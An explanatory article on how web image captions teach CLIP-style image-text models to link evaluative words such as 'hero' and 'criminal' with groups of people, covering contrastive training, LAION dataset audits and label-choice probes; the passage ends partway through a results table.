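# How Web Captions Shape the Value-Laden Words That Image-and-Text Models Learn

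## How a model learns evaluative words from captions

CLIP is a family of models that score how well a text fits a picture. OpenAI released the first of them in 2021, and developers have since used the design in image generators, dataset filters and assistants that answer questions about photographs. A CLIP model learns from hundreds of millions of web images, each paired with whatever text its publisher attached. From these pairs it learns what a bicycle looks like, and it also learns to associate certain appearances with evaluative words such as "hero", "trustworthy" and "criminal", which both describe a person and praise or condemn them.

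Most research on prejudice in these models measures associations with gender or race. Few studies test evaluative words directly, although a system that ranks applicants or flags shoppers relies on something very like them. Developers can have a model rewrite web captions in plainer language before training. This could change how a system judges people, or only the words it uses. Finding out which requires some knowledge of where captions come from and how training uses them.

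### Alt-text and its writers

Most web captions began as alt-text, the text that a page's HTML code attaches to an image in case the image cannot appear. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) notes that screen readers typically read this text to people with impaired sight and that search engines use it to index pages. The *Images Tutorial* from the W3C, the body that sets technical standards for the web, advises writers to fit the text to the image's purpose on the page, so even a conscientious writer leaves out most of what a picture shows. A printer icon should have text about printing, while a decorative picture should have none. A bird's appearance may deserve only a brief mention on a website about parks but a fuller one on a website about birds.

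Many people who write captions have aims other than describing the image. *Models All The Way Down*, by Buschek and Thorp, traces the origins of LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion image-text pairs that the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. Nearly 155 million pairs come from Pinterest, whose users learned to fill in alt-text because the site uses it to build the captions on its pages. Another 140 million come from Shopify, where sellers write with search rankings in mind. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations, supplied 72 million, and it seems to copy the words on the slides into captions automatically.

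News desks and photo agencies also write different kinds of captions. Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues (2020), in *Clue*, sorted captions by their relation to the picture. Those from Getty Images mostly describe the scene and the circumstances of the photograph, while those from the Daily Mail mostly tell a story around it. On fan sites, people write captions out of admiration. Much alt-text is of no use to anyone. According to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*, which summarises an annual accessibility survey of home pages, more than one image in four has missing, repetitive or questionable alt-text.

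Turning this material into training data takes few rules. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, which includes evaluative words such as "hero" and "criminal" as well as neutral ones such as "bicycle".

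OpenAI kept that dataset private. LAION built its public substitute from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, by extracting every image that had alt-text. It dropped texts under five characters and very small image files. Then it used an existing CLIP model to score how well each remaining image matched its text, and discarded English pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.28 (the maximum is 1). Schuhmann and colleagues report that this last step cut about 50 billion images to just under 6 billion.

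None of those rules tested for praise or blame, but the text filter for an earlier and far smaller dataset did. Google's *Creating Conceptual Captions* describes how this filter removed search-engine tags, hashtags and texts with strong sentiment, and kept just 3% of the candidates that reached it. Google also replaced names with general words, so "Former Miss World Priyanka Chopra on the red carpet" became "actor on the red carpet", which incidentally removed an honour along with the name. This process produced 3.3 million training pairs from billions of pages, and developers who wanted hundreds of times more data could hardly filter so strictly.

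### What "noise" covers

Engineers call web captions noisy, and they use the word for faults that have little in common.

Some text has nothing to do with the image it accompanies. The Wagtail project, which makes software for managing websites, reports that 12.2% of the image alt-texts on sites that use the software look like file names. Alikhani and colleagues mention the caption "a field of strawberries" on a picture of a man walking.

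Other text is accurate but incomplete. A brand, a place name or a string of search keywords can fit a photograph well without mentioning the person in it.

Other captions give the writer's opinion of the person or thing pictured. Alikhani and colleagues class these as Subjective, a category still used in *CORDIAL* (2025), which tests how well multimodal models follow the relation between image and text. Their example is "pretty garden", because whether a garden is pretty depends on the opinions of an "implicit judge". A captioning model that learns from such text may call a stranger's clothes stylish, and they ask of that output, "whose judgment is this anyway?" Google's sentiment filter had not removed all such captions from Conceptual Captions, which supplied half of the 10,000 captions in the study. The other half were machine-written. Annotators marked 6.58% of the whole set as Subjective,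 with a higher rate in the Conceptual Captions half. The 6.58% includes captions about gardens and horses as well as people.

The boundary is less clear for value-laden words. A news caption that calls a man a criminal under his police photograph may be reporting a conviction. Alikhani and colleagues would class such background as Story, text that gives information not in the picture. A reader can ask whether "criminal" is a report or an insult, but the training data contain only the photograph and the word.

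### Why "hero" differs from "bicycle"

In philosophy, a thick concept both evaluates and describes, unlike "good", which evaluates with little description, or "bicycle", which only describes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* traces the phrase to Bernard Williams, who in 1985 applied it to notions such as courage, treachery and brutality, which he called both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Calling someone courageous commends her, but the word fits only if she was willing to face risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* makes the same point with "selfish". An act can be bad without being selfish, because selfishness also requires that the agent put herself ahead of others.

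A photograph doesn't record an evaluation, and for words like "hero", "criminal" and "trustworthy", it often doesn't record the facts the word describes either. A hero did something brave, usually before the photograph was taken. A criminal broke a law, and a trustworthy person has behaved well over years. The photograph shows a face, some clothes and a setting, whereas a photograph of a bicycle shows the features that make it a bicycle.

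John McDowell argued that an outsider who doesn't share the outlook behind the word "chaste", and can't even imagine sharing it, could study everything insiders call chaste and still fail to predict the next case. He thought this because no description by itself picks out exactly the same things as the word. Not every theory of thick concepts accepts this. If McDowell is right, no visual pattern will match "hero" exactly, however many captions a model trains on. If he is wrong, some description does match the word, but for evaluative words like this one, the features it describes are mostly not visible. Either way, an image model can only learn what tends to accompany the word in pictures.

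### CLIP's training, step by step

Radford and colleagues first tried to train a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly, which they attributed to the variety of "descriptions, comments, and related text" that appear with images. They switched to the easier task of matching each text in a set to its image.

1. The program takes a batch of N image-text pairs. For CLIP, N was 32,768.
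2. An image encoder turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a text encoder does the same for each text. The program rescales every embedding to length 1.
3. It computes the cosine similarity of every image with every text, about a billion combinations, and multiplies each by a scaling factor. Training adjusts that factor too, up to a cap of 100.
4. For each image, the program converts the N scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the negative logarithm of the probability on the true text. It then does the same for each text across the N images. The average of all these penalties is the contrastive loss.
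5. It adjusts both encoders slightly so that the loss falls, and moves on to the next batch.

Writing *s*(*x*, *t*) for the scaled similarity of image *x* and text *t*, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)}}{\sum_k e^{s(x_i,t_k)}}+\ln\frac{e^{s(x_i,t_i)}}{\sum_k e^{s(x_k,t_i)}}\right]$$

The first term concerns finding the right text for an image, the second finding the right image for a text.

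Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a firefighter with the caption "Local hero retires after 30 years". The loss falls if the encoders place that caption closer to the photograph than the other 32,767 captions. A helmet, grey hair, a flag, or the fact that the firefighter is a man can all help lower the loss if they appear with "hero" captions more often than with captions in general. This is true whether a feature relates to why someone was called a hero or is just common in photographs of such people.

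### The score that the loss rewards

Suppose a model must pick out the true text for an image *x* from N candidates. The true text is drawn from the texts that accompany *x*, with probability *p*(*t*|*x*), and the others are drawn from the whole pool, with probability *p*(*t*). By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a given candidate is the true one is proportional to *p*(*t*|*x*)/*p*(*t*). The loss is lowest when the model assigns these probabilities, so the exponential of the ideal score must be proportional to the same ratio. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which popularised this kind of loss, derived this result and showed that it does not depend on the number of candidates. *OODBench* (2026) repeats the derivation for images and captions.

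There is a gap in the argument if the matching runs one way only. As *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) points out, the one-way loss fixes the ratio only up to an arbitrary function of one of the two inputs. Adding 5 to every score for one image, for instance, would leave its ranking of texts untouched. CLIP's loss runs both ways, and the only shift that both directions tolerate is a single constant for all pairs. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, state the result for this two-way loss:

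$$s^{*}(x,t)=\ln\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+\text{constant}$$

The fraction is how often an image and a text occur together, divided by how often they would if publishers paired them at random. Its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information.

An invented example gives a sense of scale. Let people of some group appear in 20% of all images, but in 40% of the images whose captions contain a certain word. Group and word then occur together twice as often as chance predicts. The ratio is 2 and its natural logarithm is 0.69. At CLIP's usual scaling of 100, a cosine gap of about 0.007 is enough to express it. That is the gap from chance. Images without the group make up 80% of the total and 60% of those with the word, a ratio of 0.75, so the difference between the two sets of images is slightly larger, about 0.010. (The sum treats all images within a set as alike, which real ones are not.)

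In zero-shot use, a trained model takes on a new task by comparing embeddings, without further training. It multiplies the similarities by the same factor before turning them into probabilities, so a gap of 0.007, though small beside LAION's cut-off of 0.28, doubles the odds of the word against a rival label with no such tilt.

The ratio also does not reflect how common a word is. If "criminal" appears in 0.1% of all captions and in 0.2% of the captions on one group's photographs, the ratio is again 2, although 99.8% of that group's captions do not contain the word. Uesaka and colleagues correct for this in their theoretical classifier by adding a term for each label's overall frequency. According to Radford and colleagues, CLIP's zero-shot classifier has no such term. With ideal scores, it would return the label with the highest ratio for that kind of picture, even if people rarely use that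 label.

These kinds of noise have different effects. Text matched to images at random pulls the ratio towards 1. If half of the captions with the word in the invented example were misplaced in this way, the group's share would fall from 40% to 30% and the ratio to 1.5. Captions that say too little weaken the link between word and image if the omissions are even, but they create a tilt if writers mention heroism for some people and leave it out for others. Verdicts also create a tilt when writers apply them unevenly, and training fits the model to them as it would to any other signal. By this arithmetic, a filter that removed the mismatched pairs would raise the ratio from 1.5 back to 2, so cleaning the data would also strengthen the prejudice.

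All of this describes what the loss rewards, which a real model only approximates. According to Uesaka and colleagues, this is because training may stop short of the best solution and because a similarity between two embeddings of limited length cannot express every pattern of co-occurrence.

Evidence suggests that the approximation is close enough to matter. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) generated images for 200,000 pairs of concepts, each combining an object from a standard recognition test with another concept. CLIP's accuracy on the object had a correlation of 0.97 with the pointwise mutual information of the two words in the training captions. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs by this measure than for the bottom 5%. Larger models narrowed the gap only slightly, from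 14.8 points to 13.4 across four sizes.

The words they studied name visible things, though, and they counted words that share a caption rather than words that go with a kind of person. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They labelled the people in the images and could predict 60–70% of CLIP's gender bias from co-occurrence in the data. Neither result shows how well the ideal score describes "hero" or "trustworthy".

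### Association, judgment and wording

What a model has learned about an evaluative word can show up at three levels. An association is a measured closeness inside the model, as when photographs of one group are closer to "criminal" than photographs of another. A judgment is the choice, ranking or score a system produces when it has to decide something about the people shown. Wording is the language the system uses in free text.

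A small association can make a large difference to which label a model chooses. In the invented example, the association shifts the score by only 0.007, but when the choice is between the word and another word with no such association, the odds favor the first two to one for every image of the group. A system that keeps only the top label would then apply the word to the whole group. The association can also be hard to notice, because objects in the image, such as a helmet and a fire hose, may shift the score by far more than 0.007.

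Results also depend on how the labels are phrased. Radford and colleagues found that a bare class name gives the text encoder no context, so "boxer" may mean a dog or an athlete. "Hero" is similarly ambiguous, since it can mean a film character or a sandwich. *Multi-Marginal Inverse Optimal Transport for Contrastive Learning Via Explicit Anchor-Positive-Negative Coupling* (2026) cites evidence that zero-shot performance depends strongly on prompts and improves when they match the "caption dialect" of the training data. The result of a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of what a model associates with a word.

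An assistant might never describe a face as "untrustworthy" and still rank that person last when a user is choosing a tenant. The way developers build assistants makes this possible, but experiments would have to show whether real assistants do it.

In 2026, CLIP-style encoders are still used at all of these levels. Developers use them to score image-text pairs when filtering training data, and LAION's detectors for sexual content and for attractive pictures run on CLIP embeddings. Some image generators use them to connect a prompt with a picture. Open assistants such as LLaVA and Molmo use a CLIP image encoder to process images. A small connecting network translates the encoder's output into a form the language model can process, and developers then train the connector and the language model on conversations. Qu and Xie found that LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images also rose with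 the co-occurrence of the words involved, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.62 on two standard tests. LLaVA tended to answer "Yes" to questions about things that often appear together in captions, whether or not that was correct.

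## What audits of caption datasets find

Because LAION's captions and image links are public, researchers can count how often a word accompanies images of a certain kind of person. Girrbach and colleagues did this for LAION-400M, about 400 million mostly English image-caption pairs that LAION released in 2021, a year before LAION-5B. Most earlier audits had examined either the captions alone or a small part of the images.

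### Labelling 200 million people

The researchers used a copy of LAION downloaded in September 2022. It held 90.7% of the original image-caption pairs, because LAION distributes links to images and some had stopped working. The researchers used an object detector to draw a box around each person it found, then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably match human ones below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 107.5 million images. An annotator checked 200 images and found no errors in 82.5% of them. In 10%, the detector had boxed something that was not a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

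For perceived gender, three models that answer questions about images sorted 3 million boxes into male, female, mixed and unclear. The researchers kept a balanced set of 100,000, mostly boxes on which all three models agreed, and used it to train a smaller classifier to label the whole dataset. For race and ethnicity, they first collected images whose alt-text contained a related word, such as the name of a country. A box entered the training set only if all three models assigned it the category the word suggested. Of the candidates for "Black", 33.5% passed this test, compared with only 2.7% of those for "Latino".

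Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. On race and ethnicity, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the human raters, and 0.654 between the two human raters. The classifier is therefore about as good as a second human rater, but human raters don't agree very well on this question, especially about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern. On gender, the classifier and the human raters never confused men with women. When the person in an image was mostly hidden, the classifier sometimes guessed from clothing, while the human raters answered "unclear".

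About 42% of the boxes around detected people show men and 35% show women. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times as many as the next largest racial or ethnic group. In more than half of the boxes, the person's race or ethnicity is unclear, so the figures for race and ethnicity are based on fewer than half of the people detected.

### Crime words

The crime list has 63 words, including "criminal", "thief", "terrorist", "parole" and "phishing". The researchers expanded an older list and dropped words such as "insane" that don't clearly point to crime. They collected every image whose alt-text contained a word on the list and set aside those with mixed or unclear labels. They then compared each group's share of the remaining images with its share of the whole dataset.

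| Group | Change in share | Co-occurrence ratio | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 1.57 | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 3.06 | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 1.51 | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 1.20 | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 1.13 | 0.12 |
| White | -22% | 0.78 | -0.25 |
| East Asian | -22% | 0.78 | -0.25 |

The third column is one plus the change, which corresponds to the ratio that CLIP's ideal score depends on. It can be read in either direction. Crime words were about three times as common on pictures of Middle Eastern people as on labelled pictures in general, and 3.9 times (3.06/0.78) as common as on pictures of White people. The natural logarithms of 3.06 and 0.78 differ by 1.37. At CLIP's usual scaling of 100, a cosine gap of 0.014 would produce this difference and almost quadruple the odds of a crime word relative to a label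 that is equally common on both groups' pictures.

The increase for men is smaller, but a group that already makes up half the dataset cannot triple its share. If men account for 50–54% of the images that show only one gender, a 57% rise would bring their share to 79–85% among those captioned with crime words. Crime words would then be roughly four to five times as common in captions for pictures of men as for pictures of women, a gap about as wide as the one between Middle Eastern and White people.

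These ratios are for a group of words combined, so the ratio for "criminal" alone could be higher or lower. For gender, at least, the direction is consistent across words. When Girrbach and colleagues looked separately at the 59 crime words that occur at least 100 times, almost all were associated more with men in the captions.

Some of the tilt would exist even if every caption were fair. Most people convicted of crimes are men, so accurate crime reporting produces more pictures of men with crime words. Pictures of people who look Middle Eastern often show armed conflict, as the researchers note. They also searched for the topics most strongly tied to each group, using machine-written descriptions of the people. Firearms and the military ranked high for Middle Eastern men, basketball for Black men, and ice hockey and ageing for White men. (The method is noisy. It tied "volcanic eruption"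 to Black women, for reasons the researchers could not establish.)

The language of the captions probably matters too. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced captions about 20 common things, such as houses and flags, to the countries they mention. In the English captions of three large datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the samples and all of Africa for 3.8%. South America's share was 1.8% in English but 26.4% in Spanish. A dataset of Arabic captions might likewise contain far more weddings and football matches from the Middle East, and a smaller share of war reporting, but none of these audits measured this.

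Labelling errors could make the measured differences between ethnic groups too small or too large. Random mistakes would shrink the differences, because White people mislabelled as Middle Eastern would pull that group's ratio down towards the ratio for White people. Mistakes that depend on the setting could widen the differences, because a classifier that took desert or military dress as a sign of Middle Eastern origin would label more people as Middle Eastern in the pictures whose captions mention terrorism.

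### Tone, traits and expressions

Girrbach and colleagues measured the general tone of captions with VADER, a program that scores text using a dictionary of positive and negative words. After they excluded captions with a neutral score, 33% of captions on pictures of men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%. A trained sentiment classifier also gave more negative labels to captions for men and more positive labels to captions for women.

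Tone varies much less between groups than crime vocabulary does. Captions of men were about 1.6 times as likely to be negative as captions of women, compared with four to five times for crime words. The average tone score was positive for every group, ranging from 0.03 for Middle Eastern people to 0.12 for women on a scale from -1 to 1. The two results overlap because a word such as "murderer" counts in both. Tone also doesn't show how a writer regards the person pictured. For example, a dictionary-based score for "War hero dies in house fire" combines one word of praise with several grim ones.

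A smaller test of 42 personality traits, taken from psychological research, is the closest these audits come to covering evaluative words in general. Most of the traits were associated more with men, both in the captions and in a CLIP model. Captions therefore connect men more often with crime but also, on the whole, with words for character, so men don't simply get the more negative words. The correlation between a trait's gender association in the captions and in the model was positive but low, and it was based on only 42 words.

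Facial expressions may convey some of the tone without captions. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, ran face-analysis programs on 79,902 faces from LAION-5B and ignored the captions. Angry expressions were more common among men than expected by chance (0.42 on a scale from -1 to 1), and happy ones were more common among women (0.19). If the word "criminal" tends to accompany angry faces, a model could associate it with men partly through their expressions. However, the expression-recognition program was right only 66.4% of the time on its own test set, and it may have learned to label men as angry more readily.

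### Hateful and sexual captions

Earlier audits looked for overtly offensive text. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, published the first audit of LAION-400M within weeks of its release. The dataset's search page returned pornography for ordinary words such as "Aunty", "big" and "Nigerian". Because the search page ran on CLIP, they then searched the captions directly. Of 37,769 captions with the word "Latina", 28.2% had a sexual term in the text or the web address. The share was 34.1% for "Desi", a word for South Asian people and culture, and 16.4% for "Nun". These shares are rough because the list of sexual terms included "hot", which can describe a drink and would also match "photo" if the program ignored word boundaries.

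*SoUnD Framework* (2023) examines words for queer identities in the same dataset. It reports that "transsexual", a term it calls generally derogatory, is strongly linked to sexual topics.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) measured hate speech by running a language classifier on 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. The classifier rated 0.298% of the first sample and 0.344% of the second as hateful, targeted at someone, or aggressive. Even if the first rate is at the top of its margin of error and the second at the bottom, the second is still 12% higher. One possible reason is that LAION lowered the minimum score it required for the match between image and text from 0.3 to 0.28 for the larger dataset.

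The classifier's ratings are open to question. One sample caption in the paper, a joke begging a man to burn his trousers, scored 0.517 for aggression, just above the threshold of 0.5. A T-shirt slogan scored low for aggression but exceeded the threshold for targeted speech, at 0.559. In *From Pixels to Prose* (2024), another detector with a looser threshold flagged 0.75% of original web captions. All these estimates are below 1%, but that still means millions of captions in a dataset of two billion.

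Removing offensive images doesn't remove all hateful captions. In a follow-up study, *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared the caption scores with the results of LAION's detector for sexual images. About 6% of the images the detector flagged had captions rated as hateful, but so did 0.24% of the images it passed. Some captions describing sexual violence against women accompanied inoffensive pictures. A model trained on such pairs can learn to associate ordinary pictures of women with abuse.

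Girrbach and colleagues applied the same hate classifier to all of LAION-400M and found higher scores for pictures of women than for pictures of men, the reverse of the results for crime words and tone. The classifier's training focused on hatred of women and immigrants, and many of its highest scores went to pornographic captions. Which gender fares worse therefore depends on the kind of condemnation an auditor looks for. A hate filter would also do little about the link between men and crime words, because captions like "Man arrested on suspicion of burglary" can produce all of it and are neither hateful nor sexual.

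*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) recounts that LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after an investigation found images of child sexual abuse in it. LAION released a cleaned version in 2024. Dead links have since made audits harder, because auditors can retrieve less and less of what models trained on. Of about a million links that Dominguez-Catena and colleagues tried, fewer than half still led to the original image.

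### Filters that make judgments

Filtering image-caption pairs can also affect which words a model links to people. LAION used CLIP to choose which pairs to keep, and Birhane and colleagues tested that step on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, below LAION-400M's cut-off of 0.3, while one calling her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31 and would have passed. The researchers wrote both captions, and the second also mentions her smile and orange suit, which are visible in the photograph. The example shows that the filter can score an insulting caption higher than an accurate one, but not how often it does so on real web pages.

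LAION later trained a program to predict how attractive people would find an image, and Stability AI used the images it selected to train early versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) compared the captions of images scoring at least 6.5 with those of the wider pool, about 1.2 billion images scoring at least 4.5. Captions that mention women were more likely to meet the stricter cutoff, while those that mention men, gay or transgender people, Jews or Muslims were less likely to. The program was trained on ratings mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, so their taste helped determine which captions the generator learned from.

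Taylor and colleagues used the same kind of ratio as in the crime-word count, and they warn against interpreting it on its own. "White" and "Latino" (with its variants) had identical scores, yet in the strict selection 9,617 captions contain "White" and only 26 contain "Latino" or a variant. "White" is also an unreliable indicator of white people, because captions seldom mention that someone is white and the word may describe a dress or a wall.

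### Whom the word describes

Word counts don't show whom a word describes, because web captions describe whole images or whole pages. A program that searches for "criminal" may also count pictures of victims, arresting officers and actors. In "criminal lawyer," the word usually describes the lawyer's field. Girrbach and colleagues excluded images showing both men and women from their gender comparison, which avoids some confusion, but a man pictured alone under a crime headline may still be the judge rather than the accused.

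Some words on the crime list do not necessarily indicate a crime. "Battery" can refer to a phone battery, "warrant" and "suspect" can be verbs, and "acquittal" means that the court did not convict.

Other words in captions don't describe anyone in the picture. Schuhmann and colleagues print a sample caption from LAION-5B that is a book title, *Becoming More Than a Good Bible Study Girl*, in which "good" isn't a judgment of whoever may be on the cover. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) found that sentences containing "black" were more negative than those with other demographic terms in every text collection it tested. But "Black" is also among the most common words in LAION's English captions, where, like "Light", it often describes objects.

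When a count is used as evidence about the people who write captions, it matters a great deal where the captions come from. Suppose 1,000 captions contain the word "hero", each on a picture of one person. 700 come from superhero films, where 80% of the people pictured are men, and 300 come from news about rescues, where 60% are. Men then make up 74% of the people in these pictures. If they make up 54% of the people in the whole dataset, their share of the "hero" pictures is 1.37 times their overall share. That ratio doesn't show whether reporters praise men more readily than women for the same rescue.

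The mixed count is better evidence of what a model learns. CLIP's training doesn't indicate whom a word refers to, so captions about film posters and lawyers contribute to the association just as those about rescuers and convicts do. The count is still an approximation, because the ideal score is defined for a whole text, not a single word. A text encoder can learn to place "criminal lawyer" some distance from "criminal", and the results of a test that uses the phrase "a photo of a criminal" may depend more on some captions than on others.

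None of these audits gives a count for "hero" or "trustworthy". The crime words are a weak basis for guessing, since these two words are used so differently. "Hero" can refer to rescuers and film characters, but it also appears in the names of video games and cameras. Web designers call the large banner at the top of a page a "hero image", and the term may enter alt-text through file names, regardless of what the banner shows. "Trustworthy" may describe firms and products more often than faces. If so, the people pictured would be salespeople and stock-photo models, and the word would become associated with suits and smiles.

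Better counts are feasible. Basu and colleagues faced the same problem with place names, since "Buffalo" may be a city or an animal. In one test, fewer than a quarter of the countries that simple word matching assigned were correct, compared with 97% for a language model that read each caption in context and looked up candidate places. They also found that a caption with the word "house" may accompany a picture of people inside the house, so they trained a second classifier, on about 600 images per object, to check that the named object was visible. For "hero", an auditor could have a language model decide whether the caption applies the word to someone in the picture, and then compare men and women separately for rescues, films and sport.

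## Probes that make a model choose a label: criminal, thief, hero

Caption counts show what a model could have learned, but not what it did learn. To test the latter, researchers often give a trained model a photograph of a face and a list of labels, and record which label the model places closest to the photograph. This forced-choice probe applies zero-shot classification to people. It is a crude test of judgment because the model must assign every face one of the listed labels.

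Suppose the list holds only "criminal" and "person", and one face has a cosine similarity of 0.21 with "a photo of a criminal" and 0.20 with "a photo of a person". At CLIP's usual scaling of 100, the scores are 21 and 20, so the odds are *e* to 1, or about 2.7 to 1. The resulting probabilities are 73% for "criminal" and 27% for "person". In an audit that counts top labels, the "criminal" rate would be 100% for a group whose faces all had these similarities and 0% for a group whose faces all had the two values swapped.

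The rate for a word depends as much on the other labels offered as on the word itself. If a third label, "a photo of a smiling person", scored 0.22, it would rank first with a probability of 67% and the rate for "criminal" would drop to zero, although the odds of "criminal" against "person" would still be 2.7 to 1.

### The 2021 audits of CLIP

Radford and colleagues ran such a probe on CLIP before its release, and *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) reported it again. The probe used 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a collection of face photographs with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups. Fourteen of the labels named a race and a gender, and the other seven were "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person".

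CLIP chose one of the three crime labels for 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female ones. By race, the rate was 24.9% for White faces, 24.4% for Indian, 19.7% for Middle Eastern, 16.4% for Black, 10.8% for Latino, 4.4% for Southeast Asian and 1.3% for East Asian. CLIP chose a non-human label for 14.4% of Black faces and for no more than 7.6% of faces in any other group.

The high rate for White faces is surprising, since crime words in LAION-400M's captions are rarer than average on pictures of White people. The captions OpenAI used to train CLIP may differ, but the list of labels could also explain the rate. When CLIP only had to name a face's race, it was right for 58.3% of White faces and 91.3% of all others. Captions seldom mention that someone is white, so a label such as "White man" may match a White face only weakly, and "criminal" can then score higher without being an especially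 close match.

The effect of the label list is clearer when the results are split by age. The fourteen ordinary labels described men and women, not children, and CLIP put 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 under a crime or non-human label. When the researchers added the label "child" and ran the same model on the same photographs, that fell to 4.3%. For ages 10 to 19 it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%, and for people in their twenties it barely changed, from 16.3% to 15.0%.

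Looking only at the top label can also miss an association, because a fitting label may outrank it without removing it. The researchers gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and 300 occupation labels, and looked at every label above a chosen probability. Above 4%, the leading labels for both sexes were words like "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a cut-off of 0.5%, slightly above the 0.33% each label would get in an even split, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

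### "Criminal" in small and large models

*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) repeated the probe on 14 public models from OpenCLIP, a project that trains CLIP-style models on open data. Some were trained on LAION-400M and others on about 2 billion English image-text pairs from LAION-5B. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database, which has photos of 597 people who stated their own race and gender. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression. The researchers kept the seven offensive labels and replaced the racial ones with "human being".

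The table shows the percentage of faces for which "criminal" was the closest label, first for the smaller dataset and then for the larger. The two B models have about 150 million parameters each, and the L model has 428 million. The number in each model's name is the width in pixels of the squares the model divides an image into.

| Group | ViT-B-16 | ViT-B-32 | ViT-L-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89 → 49 | 99 → 80 | 12 → 77 |
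| Latino men | 84 → 38 | 98 → 51 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 63 → 27 | 89 → 33 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 42 → 10 | 89 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 44 → 33 | 81 → 8 | 21 → 41 |
| Latina women | 21 → 14 | 16 → 1 | 4 → 39 |
| White women | 13 → 21 | 9 → 1 | 2 → 23 |
| Asian women | 7 → 2 | 11 → 0 | 0 → 7 |

The paper's abstract says that with more data, non-human labels became rarer and "criminal" became more common. The detailed results are narrower. "Criminal" became more common for every group only in the large model, and in the small ones it fell for every group except White women in ViT-B-16. The non-human labels were close to zero at both data sizes, and the largest drop was under 2 percentage points. (Whether larger datasets make models more prejudiced in general is disputed.)

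Much of the change was also between two crime labels, "criminal" and "suspicious person". In the large model, "criminal" rose by about 65 points for Black men and "suspicious person" fell by as much, so the share of Black men given either label barely changed. For White women, "human being" fell by 56 points, while "criminal" rose by 21 and "suspicious person" by 34. In ViT-B-32, "criminal" almost vanished for Black women, but "suspicious person" rose by 62 points. An auditor who added the two crime labels together would reach a different conclusion about which groups the larger dataset harmed.

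In every column, at both data sizes, the models chose "criminal" more often for Black men than for other men, and more often for Black women than for other women. Because all groups had the same rival label and wore the same T-shirt, this ranking is better evidence of a racial association than the 2021 figures. The size of the gap is much less certain. Birhane and colleagues write that a different choice of labels, default class or sentence template could easily flip the results.

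### Words of praise

The evaluative words in these audits were all insults. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Bias in Foundation Models*, tested praise and blame in the same way. They used five positive words ("hero", "leader", "savior", "genius" and "winner"), five negative words ("thief", "criminal", "liar", "fraudster" and "failure") and five they considered neutral, such as "person" and "citizen".

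The researchers took photographs with known labels for gender, race, age or occupation and added one test word at a time to the list of possible labels. For a picture of a male celebrity, the choices might be "man", "woman" and "hero". The models never had to choose between "hero" and "criminal". The table shows the percentage of pictures for which CLIP and two other image-text models chose the test word. The first two rows come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and the rest from FairFace.

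| Faces | CLIP: hero | CLIP: criminal | ALIGN: hero | ALIGN: criminal | BridgeTower: hero | BridgeTower: criminal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.4 | 8.9 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Women | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.3 |
| White | 24.1 | 29.4 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 25.0 | 11.8 |
| Black | 24.0 | 26.9 | 51.5 | 30.3 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Middle Eastern | 6.1 | 9.9 | 34.5 | 21.0 | 22.4 | 17.8 |
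| East Asian | 5.5 | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 |

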